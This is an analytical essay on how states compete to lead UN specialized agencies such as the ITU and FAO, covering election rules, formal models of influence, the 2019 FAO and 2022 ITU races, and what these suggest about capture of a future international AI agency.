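# Great-power campaigns to lead UN specialized agencies, and what they show about control of a single AI agency

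## How the heads of international agencies are chosen and what they control

Specialized agencies are international organizations that have their own treaties, members and budgets and work with the United Nations under formal agreements. The fifteen agencies cover subjects ranging from radio frequencies to emergency loans. Each has an executive head, whose title may be secretary-general, director-general, managing director or president, and who leads a permanent staff called the secretariat. Governments work hard to get their own nationals into these posts. The Food and Agriculture Organization will hold its next election in late June 2027, and *Phil Hogan’s UN job race* (The Irish Times) reports that Ireland, Spain, Italy, Turkey and Angola have already put up candidates. The Irish candidate, a former EU trade commissioner, is campaigning around the world with the support of two officials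 from Ireland's agriculture department. Earlier races allegedly involved much larger inducements. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) mentions debt relief, investment and jobs.

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would create one central international agency. These contests bear on whether a powerful state would control that agency if one of its nationals led it. Six existing bodies have long records to judge by. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set technical standards. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) mostly advise and help governments, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lend to them.

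### What the six bodies do

The ITU, in Geneva, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops technical standards for telecommunications. ICAO, in Montreal, sets standards for air navigation, safety and security, which national aviation authorities then apply. Both mostly produce rules, so a government that wants something from them is usually trying to get its own technology or claims written into those rules.

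The FAO, in Rome, gathers and publishes information on food, farming, fisheries and forestry, recommends policies, and gives technical help to governments that ask for it. UNIDO, in Vienna, promotes industry in developing countries. It trains people, circulates industrial information, and helps governments find outside finance for particular projects.

The IMF and the World Bank are both based in Washington. The IMF lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments, usually on condition that they change their policies, and reviews the economies of all its members. The World Bank lends for longer-term development such as power supply, transport and schooling. Both are legally specialized agencies, but they operate more independently of the rest of the UN system than the other four.

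### Who picks the head

The selection rules differ mainly in who holds the votes.

| Body | Who chooses | Votes | Ballot | Majority | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | All member states, at the Plenipotentiary Conference | One per state | Secret | More than half of votes cast | 4 years, two terms |
| FAO | All member states, at the Conference | One per state | Secret, even with one candidate | More than half of votes cast, leaving out abstentions | 4 years, two terms |
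| ICAO | The Council, a smaller body that the full membership elects | One per Council member | Under the Council's own rules | More than half of Council members | 3 years, two terms in practice |
| UNIDO | The 53-member Industrial Development Board recommends, then the Conference of all members appoints | One per state in each body | Under the rules of procedure; no provision in the constitution | More than half of those present and voting, unless the rules of procedure differ | 4 years, two terms |
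| IMF | The Executive Board | Weighted by financial stake | No fixed form; the Board aims at consensus | More than half of votes cast | 5 years, renewable |
| World Bank | The Executive Directors | Weighted by shareholding | No fixed form; the Directors aim at consensus | More than half of votes cast | 5 years, renewable |

The FAO row follows the constitution in FAO's Basic Texts (2017) and its *Secret ballot vote for the election of the Director-General* (2023). The UNIDO row follows the treaty text in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization* (2026). The ITU and ICAO term lengths come from *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009), a report for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body. The remaining entries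 describe general practice rather than treaty wording. Members do change these rules, as FAO's did in a resolution that cut the Director-General's term from six years to four (FAO, 2009).

Small states have a lot of influence where every member has one vote. The FAO has 194 member nations, and Malta's vote counts as much as India's. A quorum is 98 members, and if only those 98 voted, 50 votes would elect a head. Under an older text of the FAO rules, an election with several candidates starts with two ballots among all of them. The candidate with the fewest votes in the second ballot drops out, and voting continues until someone has a majority. A candidate therefore also needs to be the second choice of many delegations.

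A secret ballot limits a government's ability to check that a delegate voted as promised. At the FAO, staff ask delegates to hand over phones and tablets at the entrance to the voting area, which makes it hard for a delegate to photograph the ballot paper as proof for another government. A minister can promise a vote to a creditor, and the delegate can then vote for another candidate. It is also difficult to show later that an inducement worked, because the record holds only vote totals.

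A campaign to lead UNIDO or ICAO has to persuade fewer governments, at least at the decisive stage. UNIDO's constitution has 171 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, but the Conference appoints the Director General on the recommendation of a board of 53. At ICAO, the Council appoints the Secretary General without a vote of the whole membership. At the IMF and the World Bank, a few large shareholders can together decide who leads.

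Romina Bandura of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects the voting rules to shape how candidates campaign. In an interview with Kuo in *China and Great Power Competition in the Multilateral System*, she argued that candidates before a small board do best to show commitment to the institution and champion widely supported policies. When every member state has a vote, they may gain more from promises to particular groups of members. She added that most races mix the two approaches.

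Some of those promises may be improper. Zahran and colleagues heard of cases in which candidates or their governments offered delegates tours and gifts, or promised jobs, contracts and extra donations, in return for votes. They described these cases as alleged and named no country, so their report is good evidence that officials worried about vote-buying but not of how often it happened. They urged the governing bodies (the conferences, councils and boards of member states) to ban the practice.

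Custom also limits who is chosen. Of the six, only the ITU has a written rule on geographical balance among its elected officials. Yet the inspectors found in 2009 that every head of the IMF and the World Bank had come from a developed country, and every head of UNIDO from a developing one.

### What a head can do without asking

The FAO's constitution gives its Director-General "full power and authority to direct the work of the Organization", subject to the general supervision of the Conference and the Council. UNIDO's Director-General has similar authority, subject to directives from its two governing bodies. Both have more freedom in some kinds of decisions than in others.

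Heads have the most discretion over appointments. The Director-General of the FAO appoints the staff under rules that the Conference makes. The FAO's constitution puts competence first and asks for recruitment from as wide a geographical range as possible, but this still leaves the head many candidates to choose from. UNIDO's members have more control, because its Board must approve each Deputy Director-General. The ITU's head has still less choice over senior posts, because the members elect the deputy and the directors of the bureaux that do the organization's technical work. Even heads with the same title can therefore differ a lot in how far they can build a loyal senior team.

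The head drafts the budget, but the members decide on it. At the FAO, the budget level needs two-thirds of the votes cast. At UNIDO, the draft programme and budgets pass through a 27-member committee, then the Board, then the Conference, and each stage requires two-thirds of those present and voting. Just over a third of the voters can therefore block a budget that openly favours one country. Writing the draft still gives the head an advantage, because members mostly argue over priorities that the head has already put in order.

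The head of an agency has more discretion over voluntary contributions than over assessed contributions, the dues that governments must pay under a fixed scale. Governments can earmark voluntary contributions for a purpose they choose. UNIDO's Director-General may accept earmarked money if the donor's conditions fit the organization's objectives and policies. The members approve the operational budget that this money goes into, but the Director-General makes the initial judgment about whether the conditions fit.

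Agency heads have the most control over publications. The FAO's Director-General prepares a report on the state of food and agriculture for each regular Conference. Delegates can complain about the report, but the secretariat chooses the data and the wording. Heads need more consent for partnerships. UNIDO's Director-General needs the Board's approval for formal relations with other organizations, but may then settle the working arrangements alone. At the FAO, the Conference concludes the main agreements with other international organizations, and the head may arrange such things as shared services and staff exchanges.

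Members and the head also share control over access to meetings. Only the Conference can admit a new member to the FAO, by a two-thirds majority, and UNIDO's Conference can decide who sits as an observer. But the FAO's head draws up the provisional agenda, sets up panels of experts in consultation with members, and in urgent cases may convene a meeting and report to the Council afterwards. A head who wanted to limit a government's involvement would find it easier to do so through the choice of experts and invitations than through formal membership.

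At the IMF and the World Bank, the head chairs the board and leads the staff who design each loan, but the board approves the lending. The head votes only to break a tie. According to Bandura, agency heads have the most say over institutional priorities and the make-up of the staff, which fits the treaty texts of the FAO and UNIDO well.

### The duty of independence

International officials are supposed to act independently of their governments. Under Article VIII of the FAO constitution, the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any authority outside the organization. UNIDO's equivalent article explicitly covers the Director-General as well as the staff. In both treaties, member states also promise not to try to influence officials in their duties.

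Neither article sets a penalty, and enforcement is weakest against executive heads. Zahran and colleagues found in 2009 that some organizations did not apply their staff rules to the executive head, while others applied them only in part. There were also few procedures for complaints against the head, who normally made the final decision in misconduct cases. They recommended that investigators report directly to the members. The issue was still unresolved in 2025, when FAO's *Recommendation 7 of the JIU Report* compared how the specialized agencies investigate complaints against their heads.

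Some officials reject the norm openly. Lam and Fung quote Wu Hongbo, a Chinese former head of a UN department, who said that on questions of sovereignty and security "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". The remark shows how he understood his loyalties, but we would need to examine his decisions to know whether he acted on them. American discussion of the subject is more careful but leans in a similar direction. Bandura says that American staff should not advocate for US interests, yet in the same interview she recommends placing more of them in the institutions, partly because they would uphold liberal values there. Many governments would call those values the founding principles of the UN system, but a government that disagreed with Washington about what they require might see these staff as an American network.

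### What would count as capture

From here on, "capture" means a lasting situation in which an agency's decisions serve one state or bloc against the agency's mandate and the wishes of most members. This excludes a single favour, and a policy that suits China or the United States but that most members also want. It also excludes an agency that does what its dominant member prefers while staying within its mandate. A complaint about such an agency is really about the mandate.

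Ordinary influence is much more common. All large states lobby, propose texts and pay for the work they like. Lam and Fung describe a UN trust fund for peace and development to which China is the only contributor and in which Chinese officials hold four of the five steering seats. Japan had earlier set up its own fund, for human security, but with advisers of several nationalities. China's fund gives the donor more control. It does not include other states' dues or the agencies' ordinary programmes, so on its own it shows only that donors can gain influence over the projects they pay for.

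A country can have too many or too few nationals in a secretariat without anyone having captured it, and what counts as too many or too few depends on the yardstick. Bandura points out that Americans made up 4.5 percent of UN system staff in 2022, while the United States supplied more than 30 percent of the revenue. Americans look badly underrepresented relative to that contribution, but their share of staff is about right for their population, since roughly one person in twenty-five is American. The number of Chinese staff nearly doubled between 2009 and 2022, to 1,564, but that growth also means little until someone states what share would be normal.

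Four things that outsiders can observe would help to tell capture from the rest:

1. Hiring: whether the head's compatriots gain posts, senior ones above all, faster after the head arrives than before, and faster than at similar agencies in the same years.
2. Spending: whether projects and contracts shift towards the home state, its companies or its allies by more than need, price and earlier trends would explain.
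3. Published content: whether reports, standards and official statements take over the home state's slogans or drop findings that embarrass it.
4. Treatment of rival states: whether the secretariat withholds from a rival the meetings, information or help that it gives to others in the same position.

The same tests apply to a Chinese director-general, an American bank president, a European managing director or a Russian official. A positive result on one test shows a tilt. The tilt becomes evidence of capture if it persists, affects important decisions, and goes against what most members want.

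Hiring and spending need particular care during a head's first term, because a head who hopes for a second needs votes from many governments and has a reason to spread jobs and projects among them. This favouritism may be bad management, but it benefits the voting governments rather than the head's home state.

Winning an election does not show that a state controls the agency. The result shows how delegates voted, but not why they did so or what the winner later did. Chinese nationals led four of the fifteen specialized agencies in early 2020, and many commentators took that number as the measure of Beijing's control. But a win may reflect a good candidate, a split among opponents, a regional bargain or a bribe. Even a state that bribed delegates would still need the new head to deliver what it wanted, and the head could be blocked by a secretariat of many nationalities or by members, who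 can vote down the budget.

States also tend to compete to lead agencies where they already have allies and interests. An agency that favors its head's country may have done so before the election, so a fair comparison has to cover the years before and after it.

A state can also gain influence in an agency it does not lead. Lam and Fung note that UNICEF, the UN children's fund, then led by an American, and the UN refugee agency, then led by an Italian, both praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. But in the same period, Security Council members pressed Chinese diplomats to clarify or drop the phrase "Belt and Road Initiative" in resolutions, and the Secretary-General passed over China's nominee to run the UN drugs and crime office.

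## Formal models of why states compete for the post

It is not obvious why governments put so much effort into these races, since a state can influence an agency it does not lead and may not control its own candidate after a win. Several political scientists have tried to explain this with formal models. In a formal model, the researcher states what each government and official wants, knows and can do, then works out mathematically how they would behave. This can show that a motive for seeking the post makes sense, but only the records of real agencies can show whether governments act on it.

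### Delegation to an official who knows more

Most of this work starts from the principal-agent relationship, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. In a specialized agency, the member states are the principals, and the head and secretariat are the agent. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues study how an agency's freedom to act on its own depends on the authority members grant it and the rules by which they oversee it. Members cannot check every draft report or appointment, because supervision takes time and too much of it wastes the expertise they are paying for.

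An agency also has many principals who disagree. A head who uses this freedom to favour one member disadvantages the rest, and the favoured member may be the only one who knows.

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2024), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, model an agency that resembles the World Bank. Each project has a developmental value, which ordinary members care about, and a separate political value, which only the leading state cares about. The leading state announces whether it will vote for the project. The staff estimate the project's developmental value and decide whether to recommend the project. If they do, they publish their estimate, and everyone votes. The staff want only to get as many projects approved as possible.

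The staff in this model lean towards the leading state although they have no interest in its politics. For example, Malis and colleagues put the American share of World Bank votes at 15.6 percent in November 2022. Under a simple majority rule, a project the United States supports needs about 41 percent of the remaining votes, and a project it opposes needs about 59 percent. The staff can therefore put forward weaker projects when the United States supports them.

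American support makes a difference only when the other members are divided. How divided they are depends on how far they trust the staff. A member who votes on its own best estimate would combine its prior expectation μ, the agency's estimate s_A and its own estimate s_i, each weighted by its precision δ:

(δμ + δ_A·s_A + δ_m·s_i) / (δ + δ_A + δ_m)

As the staff become more expert, δ_A grows, and the members rely more on the same published number and tend to vote the same way. This makes the leading state's votes matter less. Malis and colleagues conclude that the leading state may want to stifle the agency's expertise, and may leave if the staff become good enough to do without its support. If the staff know too little, the other contributors leave instead. The contributors also do best when the leading state has a large, but not too large, share of the votes, because staff recommend fewer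 projects when they expect its opposition to defeat them.

Where votes are weighted, a leading state can expect friendly recommendations from the secretariat whatever the nationality of its head. *Individuals in Institutions* (Clark, Dolan and Hanson 2025) reaches a similar result about staffing. In its model, managers send their best people to the most important member states to win their cooperation. In an agency with 194 equal votes, one state's support lowers the share needed from the others only from 50.3 to 49.7 percent. A great power gets almost no leverage from its vote there, so it has a stronger reason to want a friendly head.

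The assumption about what staff want is the weakest part of the model. Malis and colleagues adopt it for clarity and do not claim it is accurate. Ege's *What international bureaucrats really want* (2020) reviewed 39 journal articles and found that most portray international staff as responsible and less self-interested than economic theories of bureaucracy would suggest. Staff who cared about the agency's mandate would probably defer less to the leading state. The model would be wrong if staff recommended projects of the same quality whatever that state wanted, or if its influence did not fall as the staff's expertise grew.

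### When a head has to be believed

A head who wants to help a sponsor often has to do so by persuading other governments. *A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007) models a head whose only tool is information. The head privately learns how different policies would turn out and sends a public message about it, and two governments then bargain over which policy to adopt. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the head loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it.

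Cheap talk works only if the head would have sent a different message had the facts been different. In a simplified example with invented numbers and no bargaining, a head must report whether a new satellite system is safe from interference, and half of all such systems are. The sponsor wants approval every time. A rival government agrees only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the system is safe.

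- An honest head wins approval in the half of cases where the system is safe.
- A loyalist calls every safe system safe, along with 80 percent of the unsafe ones. When the rival hears "safe", it puts the probability at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent, and refuses. The sponsor never gets approval.
- A head who leans slightly, and passes only a third of the unsafe systems, leaves the rival exactly 75 percent sure. The sponsor gets approval in two-thirds of cases.

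An openly partisan head can therefore be worth less to the sponsor than a neutral one, but a discreetly partisan head may be worth more than either. The example assumes that the rival knows how often each head distorts the truth.

Johns finds that a moderate official is the best choice when both governments must accept the outcome of the bargaining, but a biased official can be the best choice if at least one government can walk away and pursue its aims by other means. Johns illustrates the argument with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, where the United States could act without the Security Council's agreement and eventually did.

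Kydd (2003) offers a possible reason why a mediator's bias can help. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade Serbia to give way. Kydd argues that Serbia could believe a Russian warning that NATO would invade because Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate the threat. Kydd also notes a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. By the logic of Kydd's argument, a Chinese head of the ITU could persuade Beijing to accept an unwelcome compromise more easily than an American could. That would be useful to other members if they feared that China might otherwise ignore the agreement.

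Johns's model leaves out most of what an agency head does, including hiring, handling earmarked money and setting agendas, none of which requires being believed. The model therefore applies best to inspections, forecasts and technical findings. It also has only two governments, whereas an FAO conference has up to 194. It would be evidence against the model if governments bound by an agency's decisions trusted an obvious partisan's findings as readily as a moderate's, or kept choosing partisans when they could have had moderates.

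### Informal control in return for formal votes

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone asks why powerful states accept rules that give them fewer votes than their power would justify. His answer depends on what each state could do without the organization. He restates the model in *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), where he distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from having an attractive alternative to the organization, especially one that would hurt the other members. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the executive head, though using it has drawbacks.

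A state with good alternatives to an organization cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that would badly damage its interests, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise because leaving would hurt them more. The two sides can therefore strike a bargain in which the formal rules apply in ordinary times and weaker states have more votes than their size would suggest. In return, the leading state temporarily takes control when its interests are strongly affected. States rarely write this bargain down, but they design the organization so that intervening hurts the leading state, usually through bad publicity.

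In the book's chapter *A theory of international organization*, Stone defines legitimacy in terms of voluntary participation. The need to keep members restrains the leading state, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose a small state gains 10 from the agency in an ordinary year, loses 30 in a year when the leading state takes over, and would get 4 a year outside. If takeovers happen in a fraction q of years, membership is worth 10(1 − q) − 30q a year on average, and the small state stays while q is below 0.15. If extra votes raise its gain in ordinary years to 12, it will tolerate takeovers in up to about 19 percent of years. The leading state gives up formal votes in return for more room to intervene. But if intervening is too easy, takeovers become routine and the other members leave, and if it is too hard, the leading state disengages.

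Stone argues that the value of a friendly head depends on how much the members leave to the executive. Informal influence is easiest where officials decide at their own discretion and hardest where judges must give legal reasons. It is harder than in the first case but easier than in the second when states decide openly among themselves, since a powerful state can still shape the agenda. This suggests that the post is more valuable in an agency that hands out projects than in one where members negotiate technical standards. A state may also not need to hold the post to have influence. Stone argues that the IMF's weak Executive Board and strong management give the United States a back channel for controlling the organization, even though the managing director is by custom a European.

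The account predicts that the United States will seek exceptions to IMF rules only for countries that matter to it, and will get them when those countries urgently need money. Routine American interference in loans to unimportant countries would count against the account, as would strict enforcement of the rules against an important ally in a crisis. A fair test needs a measure of American interests that is independent of the interventions. If vital interests were inferred from whether the United States intervened, the account could explain any record.

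Some researchers also doubt that informal practices mainly serve the powerful. In the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Kleine argued that European Union governments depart from their voting rules mostly to help colleagues who face political trouble at home. Stone predicts that informality shrinks as power becomes more evenly spread, and he points to the EU's moves towards more formal rules in 1986 and 1991.

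### A contest over the same officials

Stone's bargain is simplest with one leading state. Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, examines what happens when several states try to influence the same officials. He assumes that the officials have some autonomy and that each state can reward or punish them to advance its own interests. Doing so uses up resources, and the states' efforts partly cancel out. Urpelainen argues that this contest is as serious a problem for delegation as officials who are biased or follow their own aims. Some states may refuse to delegate because they expect others to win the contest.

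A textbook contest, simpler than his model, shows roughly how large the waste can be. Two states compete over a decision worth 100 to each, and each one's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total effort. If they are equally efficient, each spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25, so together they spend half the value of the decision on lobbying. If one of them needs twice the resources for the same effort, perhaps because it has few diplomats in Geneva or Rome, the stronger state can expect a net gain of about 44 and the weaker about 11, so the weaker state will stay out of the contest if it can get 12 on its own.

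An institutionally weak state, which would lose the contest for influence, might still join if the agreement gave it something extra. Urpelainen therefore predicts that international agreements often favour such states. He also predicts that states may limit an agency's autonomy even when this leads to bad policies, and that a state can sometimes profit by making concessions in exchange for more autonomy. Finally, states can restrain outside influence only if those that benefit can credibly promise to compensate those that give up an advantage. On this view, the treaty articles that forbid members to influence officials would be weak, since they offer no compensation.

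Treaties that gave the weakest states the worst terms would count against Urpelainen's account, as would effective limits on influence that a powerful state accepted without getting anything in return. The account does not require a state to hold the top post, but it suggests that a state would want to, because a sympathetic head makes each later act of influence easier. Rival states have the same incentive, so part of their contest takes place earlier, in the election, and a government may campaign mainly to stop an opponent from gaining that advantage. With the United States and China both active in the same agencies, a contest between rivals seems closer to current conditions than a bargain with a single leading state.

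### What it costs to win

Stone warns that voting models can mislead, because many international organizations never vote or are almost always unanimous. Contested elections for executive heads are an exception, and simple arithmetic shows how their rules affect a campaign. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose 191 governments vote, so a majority is 96. Each government that promised its vote delivers it with probability 0.8, and no other government votes for the candidate. The candidate then needs 96/0.8, or 120, promises to expect a majority. On a 36-seat council, where a majority is 19, the candidate needs about 24.

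A candidate with 120 promises in the large electorate wins about 55 percent of the time, and one with 24 promises on the council wins about 66 percent. A 95 percent chance of winning requires about 130 promises in the large electorate, or 28 on the council, which is more than three-quarters of its seats. The calculation assumes that delegates break their promises independently. If a whole region could change sides after a late deal, the candidate needs a larger margin.

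Secret voting makes each promise less reliable. If open voting raised reliability to 0.95, a candidate would need about 101 promises among 191 voters, or 20 on a council of 36. If reliability fell to 0.6, the candidate would need 160 promises among the 191 voters, or about 32 on the council. A sponsor who cannot see how delegates voted could offer a reward that depends on the result, such as a regional project if the candidate wins. But each government would then have little reason to change its own vote, because its vote would rarely be decisive. If every other voter is equally likely to go either way, a single vote decides the outcome about 6 percent of the time among 191 voters and about 13 percent among 36.

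If every promise cost the same, winning the council would cost a fifth as much. But its members know their votes are scarce and may ask for more, and the advantage disappears if a council vote costs five times as much.

Weighted votes change which governments are worth approaching. At the World Bank, the United States is sure of its own 15.6 percent and needs another 34.4 points to reach 50 percent. At the same reliability of 0.8, it needs promises from shareholders with about 43 percent of the votes. Germany has 4.1 percent, while Sweden and Denmark have less than 1 percent each. Debt relief for a few dozen poor countries could decide an election among 191 equal voters but would add few votes here. The candidate's sponsor has to deal with large shareholders, most of which are too rich to need its aid but may want its support for their own candidates elsewhere.

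## Elections at the ITU and FAO, where every member votes

Most elections for these two posts have only one candidate. ITU members have voted on a secretary-general five times since 2010, and they had a choice only in 2022. FAO members had a choice in 2011 and 2019 and will have one again in 2027. Outsiders' knowledge of how to win such a post in an open vote therefore comes from a few races, above all the FAO election of June 2019.

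### The ITU under Zhao and Bogdan-Martin

Houlin Zhao of China won the ITU post unopposed in 2014 and again in 2018. According to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022), the last contested election before 2022 was in 2006, when Mali's candidate beat Germany's by 95 votes to 60. Zhao had a long career inside the ITU, and a commentary from the French think tank Institut Montaigne (2020) found his position unsurprising given China's huge investment in telecommunications.

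An uncontested election shows little about how a state got the post. Other governments may stay out because they like the candidate, have been promised something in return, or expect to lose, and the ballot looks the same in every case.

In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States ran against Rashid Ismailov of Russia to lead the ITU. ITU (2022) recorded 139 votes for her and 25 for him, with 172 members present and voting. The required majority was 83, just over half of the 164 votes the two received, so eight members evidently backed neither candidate. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* reported that people in the industry had expected her to win, but not by so much.

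Her record probably explains part of the margin. She had worked at the ITU for 28 years, and in 2018 the members had elected her to run its development bureau, so many delegations had already voted for her. Emily Taylor of Chatham House, a London think tank, called her "a known quantity".

The American government also worked hard for her. President Biden endorsed her, and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, presented the campaign as part of a US effort to make international organizations well run and accountable. Daniel Runde, an American commentator who wants Washington to compete harder for these posts, wrote in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune (2024) that the 2019 FAO defeat had led the Trump administration to focus on UN leadership elections, and that the Biden administration continued to do so.

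Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months before the vote. Simon Manley, the British ambassador in Geneva, said it was the wrong moment to elect Russians to top positions. Romania, the host country, withdrew visas from 14 members of the Russian delegation, and a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by alleging a plot led by Washington. The Record suggested that her outburst might have cost Ismailov votes, because he had campaigned on deliberately bland and apolitical themes. Robert Collett, a former British diplomat, noted that about 30 countries persistently vote with Russia at the UN, so its 25 votes fell short even of its usual support.

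Ismailov got 15 percent of the vote, far less than the runners-up in two other ITU elections. The loser in 2006 got 39 percent, and the South Korean runner-up in the 2022 election for deputy secretary-general got 34 percent in a field of three. Ismailov's low share looks like a penalty for the war, though an unusually strong opponent could also explain it. Anthony Rutkowski, a former ITU official, compared the race to 1959, when members elected another American with years of service in senior ITU posts while Moscow was similarly isolated. Because both factors were also present in 1959, the comparison can't separate their effects.

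The members re-elected Bogdan-Martin, the only candidate, in Doha on 12 November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, according to the ITU release carried by Business News This Week (2026). We can only infer why nobody opposed her, but custom was probably a large factor, since ITU incumbents had also run alone in 2010 and 2018. Governments could also wait until 2030, when the two-term limit will open the post, and a challenger in 2026 would have faced someone who had won by 114 votes in 2022.

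Governments still competed for the post of deputy secretary-general, where no incumbent was running. On the same day, candidates from Bahrain, Brazil and the Bahamas contested it, and none had a majority after two ballots, according to Infobae's *La estadounidense Bogdan-Martin, reelegida al frente de la UIT* (2026).

### The FAO race of 2019

The FAO's 2011 election was much closer than any recent contest at the ITU. José Graziano da Silva of Brazil beat Miguel Ángel Moratinos, a former Spanish foreign minister, by four votes. Shortly before the vote, diplomats told the Financial Times that it was too close to call because support would shift as candidates dropped out, according to a digest by KFF, an American health policy organization.

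As Graziano da Silva's second term was ending, Cameroon, China, France, Georgia and India nominated candidates to succeed him. China's candidate was Qu Dongyu, its vice minister of agriculture. He held a doctorate from Wageningen University in the Netherlands and had spent eight years as a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

The United States decided early to oppose Qu. In mid-January 2019 Kevin Moley, the State Department official in charge of relations with international organizations, told visiting American diplomats to do all they could to thwart Beijing and described the FAO race as an early test. This account is from *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer, 2019), a Foreign Policy magazine investigation based on interviews with nearly two dozen officials and experts.

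The United States then backed Davit Kirvalidze, a former Georgian agriculture minister, while its allies in the EU backed Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, a former head of the European Food Safety Authority. Many working-level staff in the State Department and the National Security Council preferred Geslain-Lanéelle, but the administration had reservations about France's positions on food security and genetically modified crops. This was a strange objection to her, because she had told FAO members in April that she supported genetically modified organisms and gene editing (Chadwick, 2019, *Race to lead FAO nears the finishing line*, Devex).

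The disagreement was still unresolved on the eve of the vote. The United States circulated a non-paper, a document that does not formally commit a government, in which it wrote that "our primary objective is to beat the Chinese candidate". It asked members to vote for whichever of the French and Georgian candidates was better placed in each round. It also accused Chinese heads of other agencies, including the ITU, of bias towards Beijing, although Zhao had run unopposed at the ITU the year before. *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns* (Chadwick, 2019) made the text public.

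Cameroon's candidate, Médi Moungui, withdrew on 21 March, and India withdrew Ramesh Chand on 13 June (FAO, 2019). Both countries, like China, belonged to the G77 and China, a coalition of developing countries at the UN. That left Qu as the coalition's only candidate, and it endorsed him on 17 June, six days before the vote (Lin, 2019).

Qu won on the first ballot with 108 of 191 votes. Geslain-Lanéelle got 71. Kirvalidze got 12, although American diplomats had initially expected him to get at least 60.

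The split between Washington and Brussels did not decide this ballot by itself. The two losing candidates had 83 votes between them, and a majority was 96, so a single Western candidate who kept all 83 would still have needed 13 of Qu's votes. A united campaign might have won those votes, especially if it had begun in January, but the totals are not enough to tell. They also don't show that governments lied to the Americans about supporting Kirvalidze. Washington had asked members to back the better-placed candidate, so some of his expected votes may have gone to Geslain-Lanéelle.

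### The vote-buying allegations

The allegation about Cameroon has the most evidence. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why does new Chinese head of UN food agency feed US suspicion?*, China cancelled US$78.4 million of Cameroonian debt and Moungui left the race soon afterwards, and critics suggested the timing was no coincidence. Africanews' *For Africa there's more than just money to repaying Chinese debt* (2019) put Chinese lending to Cameroon since 2000 at close to $5 billion, so China wrote off less than 2 percent of it.

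Moungui gave his own reasons in a letter that FAO circulated to members. The Arabic text is in *تعيين المدير العام* (2019), a conference paper on the appointment of the director-general. He cited personal considerations and his country's higher interests, both bilateral and multilateral. The word "bilateral" suggests that relations with another government mattered, but he did not name one.

No public document ties the debt relief to the withdrawal. The timing is hard to judge without knowing how often China cancels debts of this size for African governments when no election is near. Moungui may also have had another reason to withdraw. India, which depends far less on Chinese money, withdrew its candidate, Chand, too. NDTV's *China's Qu Dongyu elected FAO head after Indian candidate backs out* judged that he was almost certain to lose. An FAO source told Chadwick that the decision seemed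 to have come from the Indian prime minister rather than the campaign.

If China did pay for the withdrawal, the payment made sense, because a buyer can see whether a candidate withdraws but not how a delegate votes in a secret ballot. One withdrawal can also affect many votes. If Moungui had stayed and taken 13 votes from Qu, the election would have gone to a second ballot.

The other claims about money come from anonymous sources. A European diplomat told the news agency AFP that some members had "miraculously" seen debts or arrears in their FAO dues disappear just before the vote. Inf'OGM's *Le chinois Qu Dongyu élu directeur de la FAO* (2019) reported this and added that neither the FAO nor the Chinese delegation had denied the rumour or commented on it. The claim would matter because FAO members that fall two years behind can lose their vote, so paying a member's arrears may restore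 its vote. It is also easier to check than most, since the FAO records who has paid and when.

Lynch and Gramer also reported allegations that China had threatened economic retaliation against smaller and developing countries that opposed it. The science journal Nature cited second-hand reports that China was using its Belt and Road investments to win votes. Many people repeated these stories, but the repetition adds little evidence if they all came from the same few diplomats in Rome.

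The evidence about the secrecy of the ballot is better. A paper for the FAO's legal committee quotes the Conference's report, which records that one delegate displayed a ballot paper in the hall, in breach of the rules. The Conference decided that this did not invalidate the vote. The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022) cites unnamed diplomatic sources for the more serious charge that China pressed developing countries for proof of how they had voted. The displayed ballot is consistent with that charge but does not establish it.

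States argued about the rules for years. Western states proposed a voluntary code of conduct, and The Diplomat reports that China and like-minded states resisted stricter rules, claiming a sovereign right to photograph their ballot papers. A ministry might want such a photograph to check that its delegate followed instructions, but a rule that allowed this could not keep the photograph from a foreign government.

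Members reached an informal consensus on a draft in February 2023, according to FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023). It advised voters to leave recording devices outside and asked the secretary-general of the Conference to remind delegates not to show completed ballots.

Western governments faced accusations too, on similarly thin evidence. One source directly involved in the race told Lynch and Gramer that Paris and Brussels had used "dirty politics" to make Georgia give up its candidate. Accounts also conflicted over whom the outgoing director-general, Graziano da Silva, favoured. The South China Morning Post wrote that he openly preferred Qu, and repeated an Italian website's report that China had promised to let him stay on as an adviser. Chadwick's FAO source said the French believed he favoured China, while China complained that he seemed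 to favour France.

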